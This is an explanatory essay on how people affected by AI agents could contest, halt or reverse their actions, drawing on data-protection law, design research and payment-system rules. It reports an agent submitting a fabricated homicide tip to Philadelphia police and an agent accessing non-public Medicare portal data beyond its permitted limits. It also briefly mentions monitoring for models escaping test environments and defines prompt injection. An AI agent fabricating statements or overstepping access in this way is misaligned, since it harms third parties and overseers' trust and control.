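# Letting affected people contest and halt the actions of AI agents

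## Agents that act on people who did not deploy them

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions on outside systems. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about train times, while an agent can open the booking site and buy the ticket. An agent can work on a single task for hours, cancelling, submitting, paying for and deleting things. Many of these things belong to people who never asked for an agent and may not know that one is at work.

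An agent's usual safeguards, such as a confirmation screen, a spending limit or a stop button, serve the person who gave it the task. Other people affected by its actions have none of these. They could instead have a way to learn of an action in time and some say in whether it goes ahead.

### How an agent runs

An agent consists of a model, which is a trained system that reads and produces text, and ordinary software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a mail account. The model cannot access a calendar or a bank account without this software. The software sends the model the task and a list of the tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a proposal in a fixed format that names one tool and supplies the details, such as which page to open or what text to send to which address. The software executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, such as the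 contents of the page or an error message. The model then proposes its next action, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it.

A pending action is one that the agent has decided on but that has not yet taken effect. An action becomes pending when the model issues the tool call, and it usually stays pending for only a fraction of a second because the software executes whatever it receives. During that time, anyone with access can read the complete call, and it has changed nothing in the world. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already intervenes at this point. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a testing environment and "blocks the action before the tool call is run", then ends the task and alerts a human. Software could also hold an action at this point long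 enough for an outsider to hear of it.

Some actions stay pending longer because the receiving system adds its own delay, as a bank does with a transfer dated for tomorrow. Others take several calls to prepare and one to complete. For example, a filled-in web form has no effect until someone submits it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a case in which one of Anthropic's models submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping after filling them in.

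An agent picks each step after reading the result of the last, so a person who approves a task of several hours approves its goal without seeing a list of the actions it will involve. They could also approve every tool call, but in practice people often let agents run without checking each step.

### Who is involved

The developer trains the model. The operating company runs the agent, supplies the surrounding software, picks the tools and sets the permissions. The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow, often a customer of the operating company. An affected party is a person or organisation, other than the principal, that an agent's action affects.

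Contracts usually connect the developer, the operating company and the principal. The affected party may have no agreement with any of them, and often cannot tell which company to contact. One organisation can also fill all three roles, as when a developer tests its own model on a live website. There is then no separate customer who might notice that something has gone wrong.

Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, are flying to a wedding on a single booking that Ana made. Ana asks her agent to get them there earlier if it costs little. The agent finds two seats on the 7 a.m. flight for a small fee, shows her the change and asks her to confirm. She confirms, and the agent moves both passengers, but Ben can't make the new flight because he works a night shift that ends at eight.

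Every safeguard in this story worked. The agent followed its instructions, disclosed the action and waited for approval. The approval did not protect Ben because Ana did not know about the shift. Even if she had known, she might still have confirmed, since she gains the extra hours and he loses the flight. The airline does not obtain Ben's consent either. It accepts changes from whoever holds the booking reference, so its system treats Ana as speaking for both of them.

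Asking Ana again would not help, because only Ben knows the relevant fact. He will learn of the change from an automatic email after it is made. A human travel agent could make the same mistake, but might also think to call Ben before changing his ticket. An AI agent could contact him first too, if someone built it to.

Ben can have a say without having a veto. The trip is Ana's as well, and she may have a good reason for the early flight. It is also unclear who else should have a say. If the agent takes the last two seats on the morning flight, it affects everyone else who wanted them, and no airline could wait for all those people to agree. Standing, the entitlement to have one's objection considered, therefore has to cover fewer people than the action affects. Ben, whose name is on the ticket, has a strong claim to standing, while the strangers who wanted the seats have almost none. The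 agent must also distinguish a real message from Ben from an impostor's message or from prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it to make the agent follow someone other than its principal.

### Four remedies, in order of time

Ben can object before the agent acts. An objection is a statement by an affected party that an action should not go ahead or, if it already has, should be undone. To object beforehand, Ben needs notice, which is information that reaches him about the action, and an objection window, which is the time between notice of a pending action and its taking effect. If the airline will hold the new seats until six in the evening and the agent writes to Ben at noon, he has six hours. If his objection stops the action, there is nothing to repair. But Ana has to wait, and she may lose the seats if the airline will not hold them.

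A halt means stopping an agent, or one of its actions, before it is complete. Suppose the agent handles the rebooking by first giving up the old seats and then buying the new ones. If Ben stops it between the two steps, neither traveller has a seat. The usefulness of a stop button therefore depends on the information that comes with it, because someone who cannot see how far the agent has got may do more damage by halting it than by letting it finish.

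Once the rebooking is complete, Ben needs a reversal, which restores the previous state. He needs it before finality, the point after which nobody can reverse the action as of right. If the airline allows free changes for 24 hours, finality comes when that period ends. After that, Ben depends on the airline's goodwill and on the old seats still being for sale. Some actions are final immediately, such as an agent reading a confidential file.

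Compensation makes up for an action that nobody can reverse, either with money or with a corrective action such as a retraction sent to everyone who received a false statement. Ben missed the flight, so he buys another ticket and wants someone to reimburse him. Late notice weakens compensation less than it weakens the other remedies, but Ben still has to find out who owes him the money. It could be Ana, who confirmed the change, the operating company, which ran the agent, or the developer, which trained the model. The law is even less clear when no human asked for the harmful act. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) considered an agent that breaks into an outside company without anyone's orders, and reported that nobody is quite sure who is liable.

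Ben can't use any of these remedies until he learns of the action, and he may lose one of them with each day that passes before he does. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how long an affected party can go without knowing, even when it is a police force or a national government.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved killings. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact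 fields empty.

Anthropic's instructions for the test barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI incidents. The list reflected the company's own view of which actions are harmful. A police officer asked beforehand whether an AI system could try out a homicide tip form would probably have noticed the gap.

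The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and alerted the Philadelphia police on 7 October. (Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, when the two sides met, and says it shared the finding once its technical review was complete.) The police had not known about the tip until then. Fortune reported that they went back through the website's records and found it marked as spam and never forwarded. The department had therefore held the text for more than eleven weeks, with nothing on it to identify an AI system as the author.

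The company and the police described the harm differently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this case and several others, describes them all as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that the effects were limited and found no sign of a breach, but they called the delay "unacceptable" and objected that an AI system had presented "fabricated information" as coming from someone who knew about a killing. They also spoke of the victims and grieving families behind unsolved cases. Both descriptions can be right. The impact was small because the police department's own safeguards caught the tip, not because of anything the agent or the company running it did. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days on it, and a resident of the named street might have come under suspicion with no way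 to learn where the statement came from.

Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. These measures make a repeat less likely, but the police still depend on the company to notice and report a mistake.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case involved an agent belonging to OpenAI and a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Much of the detail became public only because Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs the timeline from those pages.

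Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in most other accounts), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one government health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company wrote to Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and reached the message on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government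 had made the breach public by 24 September.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email, close to the 81 days in Philadelphia, but the two delays had different causes. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for nearly all of its 81 days and told the police nine days after finding it. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to eight weeks, then knew about it for at least four more before it sent the email. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it meant to finish investigating and then send the agencies a full report, but concedes that it should have passed on its early findings before that. Services Australia's own staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness in the portal was still there, so a rough notice in August would have let them close it a month earlier, before anyone else found it. Waiting does have some merit,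 since an early notice may be wrong and can set off a costly search for nothing.

OpenAI, whose own agent had caused the breach, told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or of deleted data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who accepted that the direct implications were "minor" but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By then nobody could undo the reading of the files, so OpenAI could only compensate through corrective action. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and offers to help strengthen the country's cyber defences.

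Both companies found the incidents by searching their own past records, which in OpenAI's case meant what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Ben cannot expect a travel company to do that for him. The Australian government announced in November that it would create an AI regulator able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. Such a duty would have shortened the four weeks OpenAI took to tell the government what it knew, but would have done little about the eight weeks before OpenAI knew. A false statement sent through an open web form, without breaching any system, might not count as a cybersecurity incident. The duty also begins only after an incident, so it does not give people a chance to object beforehand.

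## Contestability by design, from automated decisions to agents

Long before agents could book flights, lawmakers and researchers were asking how a person could challenge a computer's decision, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. They wanted such systems to be contestable, meaning that people can challenge what a system does and get a review that can change the outcome. Much of their work carries over to agents, but it began with a simpler case, where one organisation makes one decision about one person and tells them the result.

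### The European right to contest

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Article 21 lets people object, for reasons arising from their own situation, when an organisation uses their personal data for a public task or for its "legitimate interests". The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Until the two sides settle that question, the person can demand under Article 18 that the organisation pause almost all use of the data except storing it.

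*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), summarises Article 22 as a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22(3) requires an organisation relying on a contract or consent to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their view, and a way to contest the decision.

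Contesting is the most demanding of these. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that it is more than human intervention or a general opposition to the result. An official who opens the file and confirms a refusal has intervened. But to contest the refusal, the affected person has to know the reasons for it and give reasons against it, and someone has to answer that person.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should adopt such a right too, alongside system-wide measures such as audits. They found that European regulators had given little guidance on how the right should work, so they sorted its possible forms along two axes. The first runs from rules, such as "reply within 30 days", to standards, such as "suitable measures", the wording of Article 22(3). The second runs from procedure, which covers how a challenge is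 heard, to substantive rights, which cover when the challenger should win. Their examples include takedown notices for online copyright infringement and disputes over credit card charges. For agents, rules have a practical advantage, because an outsider can check whether an agent held a booking for six hours after an objection much more easily than whether its measures were suitable.

The GDPR would give limited help to Ben, whose friend Ana let her agent move him to a flight he could not catch. Ana confirmed the change, so the company running the agent could argue that a human made the decision and Article 22 does not apply. Article 21 fits his case better, because the company handled his name and booking without a contract with him, but he could use it only if he knew the company existed. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia contained no decision about anyone.

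Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both say its version of Article 22 moves away from a general ban with limited exceptions. The proposal is not yet law. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

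### Building contestation into the system

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, found it unclear whether the right to human intervention covered only decisions made without any human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. He also warned that people might lack the information they needed to use the right, or might get a human reviewer with biases of their own. He proposed contestability by design, in which developers treat the means of contesting decisions as a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

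*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains that Almada wanted a representative sample of the people concerned to take part in the design, so that they could spot risks early and fewer people would need to contest decisions later. He also said that, at a minimum, the system should let "users and third parties" effectively seek human intervention, a requirement quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021). Third parties could include someone like Ben, who is not a user of the agent.

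Alfrink and colleagues turned the idea into a design framework in 2022. They searched academic literature from 2016 to 2021 for measures that could make an AI system contestable, and grouped them into five features of the system and six practices for developing it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, credit them with treating contestability as a property of a system throughout its life, while others had treated it as an explanation given after the fact.

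| Feature | What it does | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limit what the system can do on its own, for example by checking its decisions against a second, outside system | Developers build them in |
| Interactive control | Lets people correct or override a decision, or add missing information | Staff who run the system, and sometimes the person concerned |
| Explanations | Tell the person that a decision exists, how the system reached it, why it is justified and how to contest it | The person concerned, and staff |
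| Human review and intervention requests | Put the decision before someone who can change it | The person concerned, and third parties acting for them |
| Tools for scrutiny | Provide records and documentation for judging the system as a whole | The person concerned, and third parties |

Suppose Leila applies for a housing benefit for people who earn less than €1,600 a month. She normally earns €1,400, but in March her employer also paid her €1,500 in overdue wages. An automated system treats the March total of €2,900 as her usual monthly income and refuses the benefit.

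A built-in safeguard could catch the error before the office sends the refusal. Suppose a second program, run by an outside body, averages Leila's pay over the year. It gets €1,525 and would grant the benefit. Because the two programs disagree, her case goes to a human. With interactive control, a caseworker can also override the result, or Leila can mark the March payment as a one-off in an online form.

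If the refusal goes out anyway, the explanation has to include more than the finding that Leila's income is too high. It has to give the figure the system used, so that she can see the mistake, and the office's reason for relying on a single month, so that she can argue against it. She, or a tenants' charity on her behalf, then asks for a review. The reviewer needs her payslips and the authority to change the result, because someone who sees only the system's output can do little except confirm it. If Leila wins, she should get a new decision and the payments she missed.

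The tools for scrutiny deal with the whole system. The charity might discover from the office's published refusal rates that the system wrongly refuses hundreds of people with irregular pay, and could press the office to change the rule for all of them.

The six practices start before anyone writes code, when developers assess the likely harms and make contestability a condition for accepting the finished system. During design, they let affected people dispute how the data represents them. Alfrink and colleagues call this approach agonistic because it expects disagreement to last and doesn't try to resolve it by consensus. Developers then test the system with the people it will affect before release, and afterwards monitor it and treat appeals as reports of possible faults. They also teach people how the system works and where it fails, and outside bodies such as regulators and campaign groups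 oversee the whole process. If someone with irregular wages had helped design Leila's system, the office might have averaged incomes from the start.

The framework draws on a small set of papers, and few of their proposals had been tested in practice. Yurrita et al. likewise describe most work on contestable AI as theoretical. Alfrink and colleagues also assumed that humans have time to intervene, and they doubted that the framework would fit cases such as shared control of a self-driving vehicle. A benefits office has that time, but there may be too little of it when an agent takes its next step within a second.

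### Appeals and chains of actions

In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI and asked for comments. One was contestability, which it described as an efficient process for challenging "the use or output of the algorithm". The government received more than 130 written submissions and published 116. Lyons and colleagues read all 116 and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or similar terms. Those 65 came from companies, universities, public bodies, community organisations and individuals.

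Most respondents treated contesting as an appeal after the fact, through the same complaint procedures, ombudsmen and courts that review human decisions. In the process they described, a person learns of a finished decision, receives an explanation, asks for a review and gets a new decision, which they may be able to contest in turn. Only a few respondents, including the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, considered building a way to contest decisions into the system itself. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, so the sample does not represent the general public, but it does show what organisations that may one day run such procedures have in mind.

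An appeal suits Leila's refusal well. The refusal has a date, an author and an addressee, and her main loss is money, which the office can pay later. (Courts have a test for when the state owes someone a hearing before a loss instead of after it.)

An agent's work seldom consists of a single decision. Suppose Ana's agent moves both passengers to the 7 a.m. flight, then cancels the taxi they had booked for the afternoon, makes the hotel check-in several hours earlier and tells the bride's family to expect them both for lunch. Ben complains to the airline, which puts him back on his old flight, but he still has no taxi and the family is still expecting him for lunch. Each step made sense given the one before, so he cannot fix everything by getting one decision overturned. The airline, the taxi firm and the hotel can each review only their own part.

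Ben also has little time to object. The agent may complete all four steps in two minutes, while a company that answers complaints within 30 days could reply after the wedding. If he objects right after the flight change, the agent has one booking to restore, but two minutes later it has three bookings to restore and a message to correct.

### What public documents about agents describe

Shi and DiFranzo, two computer scientists at Lehigh University, examined how clearly public documents about agents describe ways to stop, repair or challenge an action. Their audit, dated August 2026, covers 63 documents from 2020 onwards: 46 research papers and 17 others, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each document had to describe a system that does more than produce a single text reply, in enough detail to assess at least two of the system's functions.

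For each function, the coder recorded whether the document showed it clearly, partially, unclearly or not at all. A general promise to keep a human "in the loop" counted only as partial evidence of a checkpoint, unless the document specified when the human steps in and for which actions. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because it does not repair the task's effects on the outside world. A feedback form did not count as contestability unless the document also described a review.

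| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Traces, the records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

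(Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.)

Only the framework by Alfrink and colleagues was a clear case of contestability, and it concerns automated decisions, not agents. None of the other 62 documents clearly described how someone could challenge an agent's action and have it reviewed.

The type of document explains part of this gap, because researchers who introduce a coding agent have to describe its tools but have little reason to discuss complaints. But the 17 other documents followed the same pattern, with tools clear in 11 and recovery clear in none. The figure for third parties is harder to explain this way, because 30 documents clearly acknowledge that an agent's actions affect other people but rarely describe how those people would learn of an action or dispute it.

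One researcher did the coding without a second coder to check it, which matters most for the many "partial" ratings. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that explain in detail how agents run, so the counts do not represent the field. Their separate word search found terms for tools and traces far more often than terms for checkpoints, rollback and appeals, but it cannot show whether a described safeguard works. Companies may also have safeguards that they do not publish. These could include checkpoints that still protect Ben, but he could hardly use an appeal route that was never published.

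### Where the path breaks for an affected party

Shi and DiFranzo recommend following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. A system can have a feature for every stage and still fail if the features do not connect. For example, a company may have a complaints office that cannot find the action someone is complaining about.

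Ana's permission covers her own seat. She also has the booking reference, but as Shi and DiFranzo point out, access to a customer account does not give authority over every traveller on it. The action is the tool call that changes both tickets. Its trace is in the logs of the company that runs the agent. Ana may get a summary, but Ben gets nothing. The checkpoint is the confirmation screen, which appears at the right moment but is shown to Ana instead of Ben. Validation compares the new booking with Ana's request and finds no error. Recovery is possible while the airline still allows free changes, if someone with access to the booking asks for one. For contestation, Ben has only an automatic email from the airline, which mentions neither the agent nor the company that ran it.

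Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected person can quote. It would link to a short record of the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the company responsible and how to get it corrected. Ben should be able to use the identifier without Ana's account or her original instructions. He should not see the rest of her trip, because longer and more widely shared logs create privacy problems. If the false tip in Philadelphia had carried an identifier, anyone who opened the tip would have learned that an AI system wrote it and whom to call.

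Shi and DiFranzo have not tested these proposals. Their path places contestation last, after recovery, much as the Australian submissions did. But they also argue that human attention should focus on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the one who delegated the task, and that a checkpoint after payment comes too late. Those arguments support letting Ben object at the checkpoint, while the change is still pending.

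### The burden of contesting

Critics of a right to contest say that it places the work on the people least able to do it, who have to notice the harm, understand it, find the procedure and persist with it. KPMG, the accounting firm, told the Australian government that "the onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims". Lyons and colleagues report that in a survey of 519 social media users who had experienced content moderation, 230 appealed, many without instructions or a reply. *Designing for Contestation* reports that another 245 chose not to, some because they did not know how and others because they did not expect an answer.

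For four years, Australia's government used its robo-debt system to automatically compare welfare payments with tax returns and send out debt notices. The law required the government to prove each debt, but the letters pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept the system running. It conceded that the system was unlawful, and agreed to refunds, only after a class action. Many recipients never contested their notices. Lyons and colleagues add that governments elsewhere have cited their appeal procedures as a reason to resist wider reform.

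Agents could add to the burden. Leila knows which office would send her a letter, but Ben would have to watch for the agents of everyone he shares a booking, a calendar or a document with.

One reply is to let people contest together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law review article, calls for a group right to contest AI systems, and several Australian submissions recommended class actions or representatives who could act for others. Group challenges would have suited robo-debt, where thousands of people had the same grounds for objecting, but they would do less for Ben, whose objection applies only to him.

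Others want regulators and auditors to find faults without waiting for complaints. Lyons and colleagues call contesting "the last line of defence" and put more weight on lawful design and consultation, while Kaminski and Urban want both an individual right to contest and system-wide measures. Robo-debt supports the case for system-wide measures, since the tribunal could correct single debts while the system went on producing new ones. But an auditor who examined Ana's agent would find a valid request, a correct price and a confirmation. No audit would reveal Ben's night shift, so he still needs a way to object himself.

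The work of contesting can also move to the organisation that runs the system. Some legal scholars would make the operator prove that a decision was fair, rather than make the person contesting it prove that it was unfair. With agents, the operator could also find the people affected. The company running Ana's agent has Ben's name and can ask her for his email address. It can write to him in seconds, while he might need days to find the company. He would then only have to reply. Some people will miss the message or not understand it in time, and they would still be unprotected if the company treated silence as agreement.

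## How payment systems delay, reverse and finalise transactions

Payment systems have long had to decide how much time people get to object to a payment and what happens if they don't. A bank customer has a fixed period to challenge a payment, after which it usually stands, even if the customer never noticed it. The limit for an unauthorised direct debit in Europe is 13 months, while a transfer of digital tokens may leave no time at all. Both move money from one holder to another, so the difference in time limits comes largely from decisions about who should carry the risk of a mistake. Companies that run AI agents also have to decide who carries that risk.

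### One card payment, step by step

Suppose Priya, who lives in Chicago, orders a $300 desk from an online shop on 1 March and pays by credit card. The payment involves the bank that issued her card and the bank that handles the shop's payments. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks and sets the rules they follow.

The payment begins with authorisation. The shop asks Priya's bank through the network to approve $300, and the bank answers within seconds. If the bank approves, it sets aside $300 of her credit limit, but no money moves. The bank can also refuse, for example because the purchase looks fraudulent, or ask Priya to confirm it in her banking app. An unused approval lapses, usually after about a week, though hotels and car rental firms can have up to 30 days.

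The next step is capture, when the shop tells its bank to collect the money. Many online shops wait until they ship the goods. If this one ships on 4 March, it has three days to cancel the order before any money moves. Priya has to ask the shop to cancel, because her bank will not normally open a dispute while the charge is pending.

In clearing, the shop's bank sends the purchase details to Priya's bank, which enters the charge on her account. In settlement, the banks pay each other and the shop gets its $300 minus fees, usually within a few days. From then on, the shop can return the money only through a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction. If the shop refuses, Priya can open a dispute with her bank.

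Her bank sends her statement on 20 March. Under Regulation Z, the US federal rule on consumer credit, her written objection must reach the bank within 60 days, by 19 May. She can object that she never authorised the charge, that the amount is wrong, or that the desk did not arrive as agreed. The bank must acknowledge the objection within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. She does not have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

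The bank can then recover the money through a chargeback, a forced reversal under the network's rules. Priya's bank takes the $300 from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The networks usually allow 120 days to start a chargeback, and for missing goods that period can begin on the promised delivery date. If the shop promised the desk by 10 March, Priya's bank could start a chargeback as late as 8 July, well after her legal deadline. The shop has a few weeks to respond with evidence, such as a signed delivery receipt. If the banks still disagree, the network decides.

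If Priya says she never authorised the charge, the law requires her bank to show that she did, and it caps her loss at $50. The shop usually bears the loss from online fraud, but the bank normally does if it verified Priya's identity during the purchase. The loss tends to fall on whoever could have checked and didn't, which gives shops a reason to ask for that verification.

### Direct debits, wires and stablecoins

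In a Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) direct debit, the recipient starts the payment. A gym, for example, collects its monthly fee from a customer's account under an authorisation the customer signed on joining. The gym must announce the amount and date 14 days ahead, unless the two have agreed a different period. The customer can tell the bank to refuse the collection. Once it has gone through, the customer has eight weeks to claim the money back without giving a reason, or 13 months if there was no valid authorisation.

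This is close to what Ben needed when Ana's agent moved his flight. Someone else starts the action, but the person it affects hears about it while it is pending and can block it then or undo it later. The customer gets the money back before anyone settles who was right, and the gym can still demand the fee if it is owed. But unlike Ben, the gym's customer signed an authorisation.

A bank wire is much harder to undo. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, lets a sender cancel if the request reaches the bank in time for it to act before accepting the order. After that the bank has to agree, and once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the sender can cancel only in a few cases, such as a duplicate or a payment to the wrong person. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from the US law firm Goodwin, explains that even an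 unauthorised order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Under a separate federal rule, consumers who send money abroad can usually cancel within 30 minutes if the recipient has not yet received the money.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Transfers go onto a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and within seconds or minutes nobody can remove them. There is no bank between the sender and recipient to hear an objection, so the sender depends on the recipient to return the tokens. Some issuers can freeze tokens, typically when the police or a court asks, but a freeze only stops a thief from spending the tokens and does not return them to the victim.

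| Payment | Stopping it beforehand | Undoing it afterwards | Burden of proof | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card (US) | The customer's bank can decline it, and the shop can cancel before capture | The customer has 60 days from the statement by law; network rules usually give the bank 120 days | The bank has to show that the customer authorised the charge; the shop has to answer other complaints | The shop, or the customer's bank if it verified the buyer |
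| SEPA direct debit (consumers) | The customer can refuse the collection, normally after 14 days' notice | Eight weeks for any reason, 13 months if unauthorised | None for eight weeks; after that the recipient has to produce the authorisation | The recipient, who can still claim a genuine debt |
| Bank wire (US) | The sender can cancel until the bank accepts the order | In a few cases, with the bank's agreement; one year to object to an unauthorised order | The bank has to show that it followed the security procedure | The sender, if the bank followed the procedure |
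| Stablecoin transfer | Nobody, once the network has confirmed it | Only if the recipient agrees | No procedure exists | The sender |

Some systems built for agents use the last of these. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes on a June meeting, describes stablecoins as the default way to settle such payments, because they work around the clock and software can control them. One protocol, x402, had reportedly enabled more than 150 million transactions, although its volumes had since fallen considerably. An agent that pays this way doesn't have to wait for a bank, but its principal gives up the rights that Priya has with her credit card.

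### The British power to hold a payment

Banks in the UK normally have to deliver a domestic transfer by the end of the next business day, and most transfers arrive within seconds. This speed helps fraudsters who trick people into sending them money, known as authorised push payment fraud because the victim makes the payment. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects such a fraud has been able to hold the transfer until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. The press calls this a 72-hour delay because it adds three business days to the normal limit.

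Suppose George orders a transfer of £6,000 on a Friday to a man who phoned him and claimed to be a police officer protecting his savings. The bank can use its power to delay the payment only if it establishes reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of Monday. It then has until the end of Thursday to pay or refuse.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, explains the test in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Reasonable grounds need an objective basis in fact. They require more than speculation, but the bank need not know that a fraud has occurred. An unusual payment justifies only further questions, so the bank cannot hold George's money merely because he has never sent £6,000 before. It would have a much stronger case if other customers had reported the same account.

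The draft guidance had listed risk factors, but the FCA removed the list after most firms that commented on it objected. They said it would go out of date and push banks to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others wanted to keep the list because they feared legitimate payments would be held up without it. The result combines the two forms of regulation that Kaminski and Urban distinguish, with a flexible standard for when a bank may delay a payment and fixed rules for how long.

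The bank can use the time only to contact George or others relevant to the payment, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and to find out whether it should pay. It must pay as soon as it establishes that it should, even if that is Tuesday morning. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) describes the aim as giving banks time to "break the spell" of the fraudster. The bank may also try to dissuade George from sending the money by another route.

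The bank has to tell George by the end of Monday that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from him. The FCA adds that the bank should give him enough information to understand the risk, and will probably need staff he can reach by phone or in a branch. The bank does not have to notify him if doing so would be unlawful, for example because it would tip off a suspect, or if the bank comes to suspect that George is part of the fraud.

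The bank is also liable for some of the harm the delay causes. If the delay makes George late with a credit card bill, the bank owes him the resulting interest and late fee, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. But the FCA reads this liability narrowly, so George bears the loss himself if he misses out on a good investment because his money was stuck.

An honest recipient gets less protection. Some respondents described a shop that sees no money arrive, assumes the customer has cancelled and keeps the goods, only to receive the payment days later. The FCA encourages the two banks to share information but does not require it. It also declined to make banks notify payment initiation services, which start transfers from a customer's account with the customer's permission and could have warned the shop. The shop is an affected party, but the rule does not require anyone to tell it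 that its payment is on hold.

The consumer group Which? and UK Finance, which represents banks, supported the plan, but payment companies were less happy. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024), Alex Reddish of the payment company Tribe Payments warned of late fees, damaged credit records and cash shortages at businesses. Ryta Zasiekina, founder of the consultancy Concryt, worried about delayed mortgage payments and argued that better fraud detection would do more good. Others feared that banks would use the power against customers of newer financial firms. John Burns, a former regulator, replied that sending money to such a firm is not in itself a reasonable ground for suspicion. The compensation rule addresses the complaint about late fees but not the one about credit records.

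Whether the delay is justified depends partly on how many honest payments banks hold for each fraud they stop. The FCA expects each bank to record why it held a payment, for how long, and whether it eventually paid, and to hand over these records on request. In November 2024 it planned to collect data through its ordinary supervision first and to consult on permanent reporting later. The guidance does not require banks to publish anything, so it gives the public no way to judge how often banks use the power or use it wrongly.

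The power could apply to some payments by agents. The FCA expects banks to treat a transfer started through a payment initiation service like one the customer ordered directly, unless they have evidence that justifies treating it differently. If a thief used prompt injection to make George's agent send a payment to the thief, someone other than the payer would have been dishonest, so a bank with grounds to suspect this could probably hold the transfer. If the agent misunderstood George, nobody has been dishonest and the power does not apply, however odd the payment looks. The power also does not cover card payments, because the payee initiates them.

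### Signed mandates for agents

A bank can see how much an agent spent but may not know what the customer asked it to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this by having the customer sign a record of what they permitted. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which covers purchases made while the customer is away, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards.

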